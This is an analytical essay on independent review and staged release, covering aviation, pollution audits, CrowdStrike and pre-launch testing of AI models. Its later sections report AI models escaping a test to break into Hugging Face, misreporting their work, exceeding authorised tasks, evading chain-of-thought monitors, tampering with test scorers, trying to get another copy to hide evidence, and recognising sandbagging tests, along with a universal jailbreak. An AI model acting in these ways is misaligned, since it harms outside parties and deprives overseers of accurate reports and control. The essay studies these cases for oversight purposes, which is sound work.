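The FAA had meanwhile taken back from Boeing the final step, issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems. FAA officials tried to return this power to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The plan stalled in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

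The FAA was more careful the second time. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and the agency compared the results. After eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both, so Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates for the two aircraft on 20 July 2026, according to FAA (2026). In May 2025, the agency had already renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years.

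Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both groups of inspectors saw aircraft from the same production lines. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them, and similar results could mean that both groups missed the same defects. The test also covered only whether finished aircraft matched their approved designs. An inspector who checked an early MAX perfectly would still have passed it, because the fault in MCAS was in the design.

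### An experiment with pollution auditors

The MAX case doesn't reveal how much it matters who pays a reviewer, because the FAA's own staff also missed the flaw. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly audits by private firms. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as the voting-machine vendors had done, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

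Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
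2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level was. They reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from a chimney, but 59% did according to independent measurements. Some auditors may not have taken a reading.

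Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The same firms that submitted false reports for factories that paid them were more honest about factories that didn't, so differences in skill or character between firms cannot explain the result.

The new system made reports more accurate and also modestly reduced pollution. Factories in the new system cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, on a measure that combines several pollutants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator punished extreme violations most severely, which probably gave the worst factories the strongest reason to clean up once they could no longer buy a good report.

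Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment gave the auditors financial independence and some managerial independence, since a factory could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The repeat measurements made a false report likely to be discovered. Without them, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might have invented the readings without visiting the factory. None of the changes gave auditors a better understanding of the factories, so the experiment provides little evidence about technical independence.

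### From chimneys to new technology

Measuring dust in a chimney is much easier than judging a new technology. The law sets a limit, and a second person with the right equipment can check whether the first measurement was roughly correct. Two engineers asked in 2016 whether MCAS was safe might have disagreed in good faith, and it took two crashes to show who was right. A regulator can't reward a reviewer for accuracy if it won't learn the right answer for years.

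Random assignment is also harder to arrange. Gujarat had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, but only a few people may understand a new flight-control system, and most of them may work for its manufacturer or hope to. A regulator that assigned reviewers at random might get someone independent who knew too little to find the flaw.

However, the pressure that Gujarat's auditors felt may well be stronger in these cases. An auditor has to lie to record a false reading, but a reviewer of a new design can help a client by accepting a generous assumption, such as a four-second response, and may sincerely believe it. Reviewers who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to do this even if nobody asks them to. The same concern arises when AI companies choose their own evaluators.

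A regulator could still use parts of the Gujarat arrangement. It could choose the reviewer and charge the developer a fixed fee, much as California did for its 2007 voting-machine review. It could also repeat the measurements in a review. For the MAX, the FAA could have put ten ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, triggered MCAS without warning and timed their responses, although nobody could have checked the aircraft's overall safety by repeating a measurement.

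## Releasing a system in stages, 2019 to 2026

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few people, watches what happens, and then decides whether to let in more. This gives the developer some evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary use before a full release, which reviewers can study a system for years without learning. It also limits how many people a mistake can reach.

Drug trials are the older model for staged release. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, then to as many as a few thousand. Doctors look for harm at each step, and after the last one the regulator decides whether to allow general sale. The regulator keeps collecting reports of side effects once the drug is on sale, because some are too rare to appear among a few thousand patients.

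Waiting between doses matters as much as keeping the group small. In March 2006 doctors in London gave six volunteers the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms took about an hour to appear. By then all six had received the drug, and all six became critically ill. If the doctors had waited a day after the first man, they would probably have harmed only him.

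### The arithmetic of a stage

Suppose a fault harms each user independently with probability p. The chance of at least one case in a stage of n users is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes that p is 1 in 10,000, and its last column also assumes that the developer notices only a tenth of the cases.

| Users in the stage | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Chance that the developer notices one |
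|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 26% |

A fault that harms one in 10,000 users would probably go unnoticed in a stage of 1,000 users, then harm 10,000 people in a product with 100 million. A stage of 30,000 would probably reveal it, but would also harm about three people. By the 3/n bound, a stage large enough to probably reveal any other rare fault would harm about the same number. Stages therefore work best when a fault produces some milder warning sign before it hurts anyone.

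The last column shows why a stage needs monitoring. A developer also needs a stopping rule, which states in advance what result would halt the expansion. A developer who sets that threshold only after seeing a bad result will be tempted to explain the result away, especially if customers are already waiting. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, although its own analysts expected more crashes. Finally, the developer needs a way to withdraw the system, since halting the expansion does little for people who already have it.

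### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes coherent text, in February 2019. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Versions with more parameters generally wrote better text. At first, OpenAI published only the smallest version. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

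| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code for a detector |

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI changed its position in May, from withholding the full model to releasing larger versions step by step. Anyone could download each version, so the stages did not limit the number of users as those of a drug trial do.

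Between releases, OpenAI gave four universities access to the larger models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model had been trained further on a specialised subject.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable samples by hand, and asked people whether they were credible. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored about 75%, close to the real articles. In a second study, without hand-picking, the difference between the two largest versions was smaller than the difference between the 355-million and 774-million versions. This suggested that the last release would add less risk than the one before it. Readers who noticed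 a mistake often excused it because the story seemed plausible.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. It quickly learned to produce text that fitted each ideology. The extra training made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums for misuse of GPT-2. It found people discussing misuse, but little sign that they had the skill or plans to carry it out. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, as Solaiman and colleagues partly acknowledge, because governments and skilled criminals were the most able to misuse the model and the hardest to observe.

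### Precaution or publicity

Some AI researchers thought the staged release of GPT-2 was a smart precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI replied that it was an important experiment in handling high-stakes research, and its conduct gives this some support. By November other groups had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 protected very little, but OpenAI still finished the planned stages to give other developers a complete test case.

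A more substantial criticism was that withholding a model also keeps it from people who want to defend against it. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had built GROVER, a similar model for generating fake news, and found that it was also good at detecting its own output, so they argued that developers should release large models. OpenAI answered that release also helps people who want to misuse a model, and that no detector is perfect. OpenAI's own best detector used a different kind of model from GPT-2 and recognised text from the largest GPT-2 about 95% of the time.

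OpenAI's results partly support the critics, though. Detectors it trained on text from small versions did worse on text from large ones, so an outsider who had only the small version would have built a weaker detector. The sample texts OpenAI published in May reduced this problem.

The delay in releasing GPT-2 also depended on nobody else building an equivalent model. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2, then decided not to publish his model after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University also replicated it and published their model, partly to show that they could build one.

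In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, might change its plan for the largest one. It gave no threshold, so this was a weak stopping rule. OpenAI also could not have withdrawn a version that turned out to be dangerous, because it had published the weights (the learned values needed to run the model) and people had already copied them.

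### What CrowdStrike's customers received all at once

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches companies' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, so an error there can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new detection rules. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

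CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch that was five months old:

1. In February 2024 the company added a new type of rule. Its definition had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20.
2. Developers tested the new type with 12 automated cases. All of them had a wildcard in the last field, which means "accept anything", so Falcon never looked for the missing value.
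3. CrowdStrike sent customers several sets of rules of this type. These also had the wildcard and worked normally.
4. On 19 July a new rule asked for a specific value in field 21. A checking program approved it, because it too assumed that Falcon supplied 21 values.
5. Falcon looked for the value, read past the end of the list in the computer's memory, and crashed. It had no check to stop it from reading too far.

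The earlier rules had been a kind of trial, but they could not have revealed this fault on any number of machines, because they could not cause a crash. The Therac-20's years of safe use were misleading in a similar way, because its hardware had kept the beam off whenever the software went wrong.

The file of 19 July, by contrast, would crash almost any Windows machine that loaded it. By the formula above, a fault that affects even half of all machines has a 99.9% chance of appearing in a group of ten. CrowdStrike could have found the problem by sending the file to a few dozen computers and waiting an hour.

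CrowdStrike had been more careful with Falcon itself, putting each new Windows version through long internal testing and a Microsoft certification scheme. It classed the rule files as configuration data, not code, and sent them out quickly so that customers could recognise new attacks. This was a good reason for speed, but the rules could still crash the computer. Microsoft's scheme tested Falcon with the rule files that existed at the time, so it could not cover one that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

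CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half. This protected machines that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others could not stay running long enough to receive a repair, so technicians had to fix them by hand. By 29 July the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules first to a small test group, then to successively larger ones. It waits after each step to collect data, and reverses the update if something goes wrong. Customers can choose when and where they receive new rules. The company also corrected the number of fields, made Falcon check the length of the list, and began testing every field with values other than a wildcard.

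CrowdStrike also hired two outside security firms to review Falcon's code, starting with the part that failed, and began reviewing its own quality process from development to release. The firms could look at the code afresh, although CrowdStrike had chosen them. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that many readers noticed how little the company's analysis covered the organisation behind the failures. A code reviewer can find a missing length check, but is less likely to find out why CrowdStrike, which knew about staged release, did not use it for these files.

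### Choosing who goes first

The most capable AI models now usually run on computers that their developers control, so the developers can decide who may use a model, monitor what those users do and cut them off. OpenAI could do none of this with GPT-2.

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself. OpenAI soon offered its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders" first, as Çelebi reported in *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026).

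The first organisations to get one of these models gain an advantage, whereas the first people to take a new drug accept a risk that later patients avoid. The organisations can find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have a similar tool. A first stage without incidents is therefore a poor reason to expand access. The developer would do better to ask how many of those flaws the organisations have repaired.

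Whoever chooses a system's first users has power over them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. Without one, outside researchers might fear losing that access if they published something unflattering. Gujarat's auditors had the same problem when the factories they audited could replace them.

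### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and tightened its security. In August it warned that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous abilities.

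On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In one test, Astra wrote a web page that broke through a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer that opened it.

Two days later OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, which gives vetted users access for defensive work. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that even this short wait annoyed some users, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's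 chief executive, apologised. A few days is long enough to notice a fault like CrowdStrike's, but few other kinds of problem.

OpenAI also released Astra with different limits for different people. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a stricter one. A small group of testers could use more of Astra's hacking ability, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders later. This lets most people use the model while its most dangerous part stays in an early stage of release, but it works only if users can't get around the limits. In tests with prompts that try to trick a model into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other software to catch some of the prompts that Astra doesn't refuse.

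OpenAI also based tests on the Hugging Face break-in, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests, risks and safeguards that came with the model, notes that observing no failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

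The system card also describes a problem for any later stage of release. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI had not seen it do this unprompted often enough to change its view that Astra was the better-behaved model. But if monitors miss more misbehaviour, a developer is closer to the last column of the earlier table, where even 30,000 users will probably reveal nothing.

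### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it did not check with users before going beyond the tasks they had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

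OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This improvement may have been part of the cause, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also exceed its limits. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer stopping a release between stages. OpenAI gave up a product launch before any customer had the model. Outsiders can't judge how strict the company's standard was without the threshold and the test results, and later events make it more important to know.

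OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But when reporting on its work, it was more likely to leave out obstacles it had met, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was similar. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so the new model may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1. OpenAI said it was investigating the omissions.

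In OpenAI's own test with recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on hacking requests, and conceded that this would obstruct some legitimate research. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that subscribers to several ChatGPT plans got the model at launch, instead of waiting a few days as in September. OpenAI planned to give a version with fewer refusals only to a smaller group that it had approved separately.

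### The stage before the first stage

A developer's own staff may use a model for weeks before any customer gets it. They give it real work, such as writing code, and often access to internal systems. This internal deployment is effectively a stage of release, and the developer alone usually decides when it starts.

It can also harm people outside the company. Hugging Face was not a customer trying out a new model. Nobody there had agreed to take part in a test, whereas volunteers in a drug trial at least know that they are in one. In a separate incident, one of OpenAI's experimental models got into an Australian health system's database.

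OpenAI accepts that a model can take harmful actions without permission during development as well as after release. For Astra, it required behavioural tests that could block internal use, then restricted the model's use for a period before more staff could use it as a coding agent. It monitored every task in which the model could use tools, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. These steps give internal deployment much of what a good stage needs. The company also based its monitoring of customers' tasks on what it had learned from monitoring its own.

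The people monitoring internal use work for the developer, however, and they depend on the model more as it becomes more useful. Many OpenAI employees use the smaller GPT-6.2 model by default, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A stopping rule that halts a product launch disappoints customers, but one that halts internal use would also take away tools that staff rely on, perhaps including some of the staff who have to decide whether to stop.

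### What small stages miss

A developer can no longer withdraw a model once its weights are public, even if it didn't mean to publish them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that someone leaked them 12 days later. A developer that releases a model in stages therefore has to protect the weights from the beginning, as OpenAI tried to do by encrypting Astra's weights.

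The arithmetic also holds only if early users resemble later ones. Daybreak's members are vetted defenders, so a month without misuse among them would reveal little about what criminals might do. Later users are also not independent of each other. If one person finds a way around a model's limits and posts it online, a failure that had happened once in a million conversations can happen thousands of times in a day.

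Delayed harm is harder to detect, because adding users doesn't reveal it sooner. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes how a model that assists with AI research might alter test results or produce bad training data. The work could look ordinary and do no immediate harm, then weaken the safety measures on a later model. A release stage would reveal the damage only if it lasted until that later model was in use, and by then the company would have made several more release decisions based on the corrupted research.

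## Outside testing of AI models before launch, 2022 to 2026

AI developers often give outsiders a few days or weeks to test a new model before launch. OpenAI first did this on a large scale with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and chemistry, looked for dangerous answers before the launch in March 2023. These red teams had only black-box access, unlike California's reviewers, who had read the voting machines' source code.

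OpenAI also let a small research group, now the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), test whether GPT-4 could gather money and copy itself to other computers without help. The group found that it could not. METR's *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* later said that this was an informal pilot and that nobody should call it an audit. The group's staff worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what they found and no formal assurance that their results would affect the launch.

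For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages. They worked from March to late June 2024, although the public had been using the text version since May.

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would improve their testing. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) reported more red-teaming but no meaningful accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who read the companies' replies, could not tell whether they would have done the same without the promises.

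Britain has been building an evaluation team since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They could advise the companies but had no power to stop a launch.

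Results from before 2025 are out of date because later models can do far more, but the arrangements for outside testing have lasted. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in 12, and the other three covered Chinese models that METR tested by itself. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of institutes. It published guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, in July 2026.

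### From contract to system card

OpenAI described its usual arrangements, with excerpts from its contracts, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A test runs roughly like this:

1. The testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers to pay them, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.
2. OpenAI gives them remote access to a version of the model. For some tests it adds the model's chain of thought, or a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, however harmful. This lets the testers measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.
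3. The testers apply their own methods. They may set the model tasks with known answers, try to trick it into breaking its rules, or ask specialists to judge how much it would help a beginner.
4. They send OpenAI whatever they want to publish. OpenAI checks the draft for confidential material and factual mistakes, and must approve it in writing.
5. OpenAI puts a summary in the system card. The testers may also publish a longer report of their own.

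In one excerpt from the contract terms, confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released, along with the testers' own work based on them. Because "models" includes versions and snapshots, results from testing an early version seem to stay confidential even after OpenAI releases a later one. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

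METR also has its own secrecy rules, with six levels of confidentiality. It explained in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that its staff refer to unreleased models by code names, and that only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with.

The developer usually controls the summary of the test results as well. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it has "the final say" on what goes into its system cards, although it shows testers the summaries first. Google DeepMind's outside testers gave the company their data and analyses, and company experts rated the harm and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, so outsiders could not ask them what they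 had found.

### Days instead of months

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before launch, but people testing o3 in spring 2025 had only days. People involved told the Financial Times this and described the newer tests as less thorough, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. METR's work on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, took 15 days in all, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models.

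In those 15 days, METR still found that o3 tried to get a good score by cheating in about 1% of its attempts. On one task, which asked it to make software run faster, it tampered with the program that measured the speed in 5 of its 24 runs. METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it warned that tests on a finished model allow outsiders to give only limited assurance, and that a model that hid its abilities might not reveal this in its outputs.

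Short tests tend to miss flaws that take a long time to find. Suppose testers need 40 working hours on average to discover a flaw, and are equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance that they find it within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/40), which is 55% after four eight-hour days and 98% after twenty days. For a flaw that takes 200 hours on average, the chances fall to 15% and 55%.

Several evaluation groups have adopted AEF-1, a standard under which an independent test often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days for GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work to fit. It got four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

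Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the imbalance on the companies' bargaining power. A tester who turns down a four-day test doesn't get to test the model at all, and the company can usually launch anyway. Evaluators often get limited access and information as well as little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

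OpenAI said the schedule was shorter because automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is plausible for tests that a computer can mark, such as a set of biology questions, but less convincing for red-teaming, where people need time to think of an attack that nobody has tried.

Test scores also depend on how much computation a model is allowed to use. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI noted that models performed up to 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when the UK institute let them use ten times as much computation, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that testers report such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. A score is also a lower bound when the tester runs out of time.

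### Testing a version that nobody will use

Testers may also spend their few days on a version other than the one released. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of o3, which are snapshots taken before training ends, though OpenAI says it gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates. A former technical employee of OpenAI called testing checkpoints bad practice. The company replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder.

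Testing a "nearly identical" model may be good enough for measuring ability, since a model that can solve hard problems one week will probably still solve them the next. It is less adequate for checking safeguards, because one change to a filter can close a gap or open a new one.

The UK institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in April 2026. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets around a model's limits on many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside red teams had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But the institute could not check the final configuration, as Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

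Hashim complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that its repair had worked, and that the company was "grading its own homework". He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The repair may have worked, and OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI could have answered the complaint by giving the institute another day or two with the launch version. The first jailbreak had taken six hours to find, so even a short second test would have been informative.

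### Reports that arrive after the launch

A report published after a model's launch can't help anyone decide whether to start using the model. The dates on METR's list show that such late reports were common in the early years.

| Model | Launch | METR's report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 19 weeks |
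| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 5½ weeks |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |

The companies did not necessarily cause the delays, since a tester can keep working with a model after it goes on sale. A developer may also have received the results privately before the launch. But customers and other researchers had to wait, and some findings probably never became public. Outsiders cannot count those, because the testers who know about them have signed agreements not to discuss them.

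By the time of GPT-5, METR was also getting better information. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model, and METR used another AI model to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance. Both steps made METR more confident in its results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

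METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, illustrates how an outside tester could by then get extensive access but still conclude little. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, along with a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to setting up the model's tools and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Because METR had the finished model, this evaluation avoided the problem with o3.

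METR wanted to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person takes. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

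Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods, and on one task it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts.

The way a tester counts cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person ten hours. It succeeds honestly on three, fails honestly on three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its horizon is under ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is over ten hours. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about ten hours.

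METR's real estimates were much further apart:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The largest estimate is at least 23 times the smallest. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate went far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable. In that range there are few or no failures to show where the curve falls, so the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the formula. When METR discarded the cheating, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

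None of the three methods is clearly right. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may underestimate its ability. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail, discarding those attempts removes failures and makes the model look more capable than it is. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

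Cheating by models during tests had been a growing problem for over a year. METR had counted o3's cheating attempts as failures, which made little difference because they were only 1% of its attempts. According to OpenAI, excluding GPT-5.4's cheating cut its estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been correct, but because the independent measurement had failed, it rested partly on the developer's own evidence.

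### What OpenAI's approval meant

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information, not for conclusions it disliked. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could freely publish any part that relied only on information that was now public.

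But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR still supported the arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluation should operate, without the extra friction of a formal relationship.

METR seems to have been free in practice, and its disclosure was unusually frank. When the publisher of a report has not disclosed anything similar, readers can't tell whether a developer used its veto. Even an unused veto could affect a report, if testers leave out a harsh sentence because they expect an argument about it.

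Money is a smaller problem for METR than it was for the voting-machine laboratories, because METR runs on donations and refuses payment for its evaluations. It does accept free access to the companies' models, and according to NPR, it has acknowledged that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, the safety-case researcher, thinks such connections are hard to avoid in a small field where the experts have usually worked together.

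### Models that know they are in a test

Sol's cheating was at least easy to see. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, reasoning that if the company's monitoring caught this much, it would probably catch something worse.

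METR saw the limits of this argument too. If a future model misbehaved much less, the developer might have fixed the problem, or the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR said nobody could tell which from an ordinary pre-launch test.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty when it tested GPT-5.5 for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. It set up a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or cancel its launch. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But OpenAI reported that in 52% of these samples the model's reasoning contained clear signs that it recognised a test of its behaviour, compared with 0% in a comparison group without the threat. The model may therefore have answered correctly because it was honest or because it realised that its honesty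 was being tested.

Apollo argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that black-box tests are becoming less useful for this reason. White-box access, which includes a model's weights and internal activations, might let researchers look for signs of deception that don't appear in the text the model produces. The deepest access to o3 that OpenAI reported to the Future of Life Institute was a remote connection to a model without its usual filters and refusals. O’Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends standard terms of access for outsiders and stronger safeguards after launch in case the tests were misleading.

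### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a good test does not improve safety if the developer ignores the results. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to outside tests.

The team collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation groups from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning that tests had revealed something that counted as a possible safety hazard under the companies' own published standards, in a model or developer the team could identify. Of the 211, 179 met the team's criteria for a significant risk.

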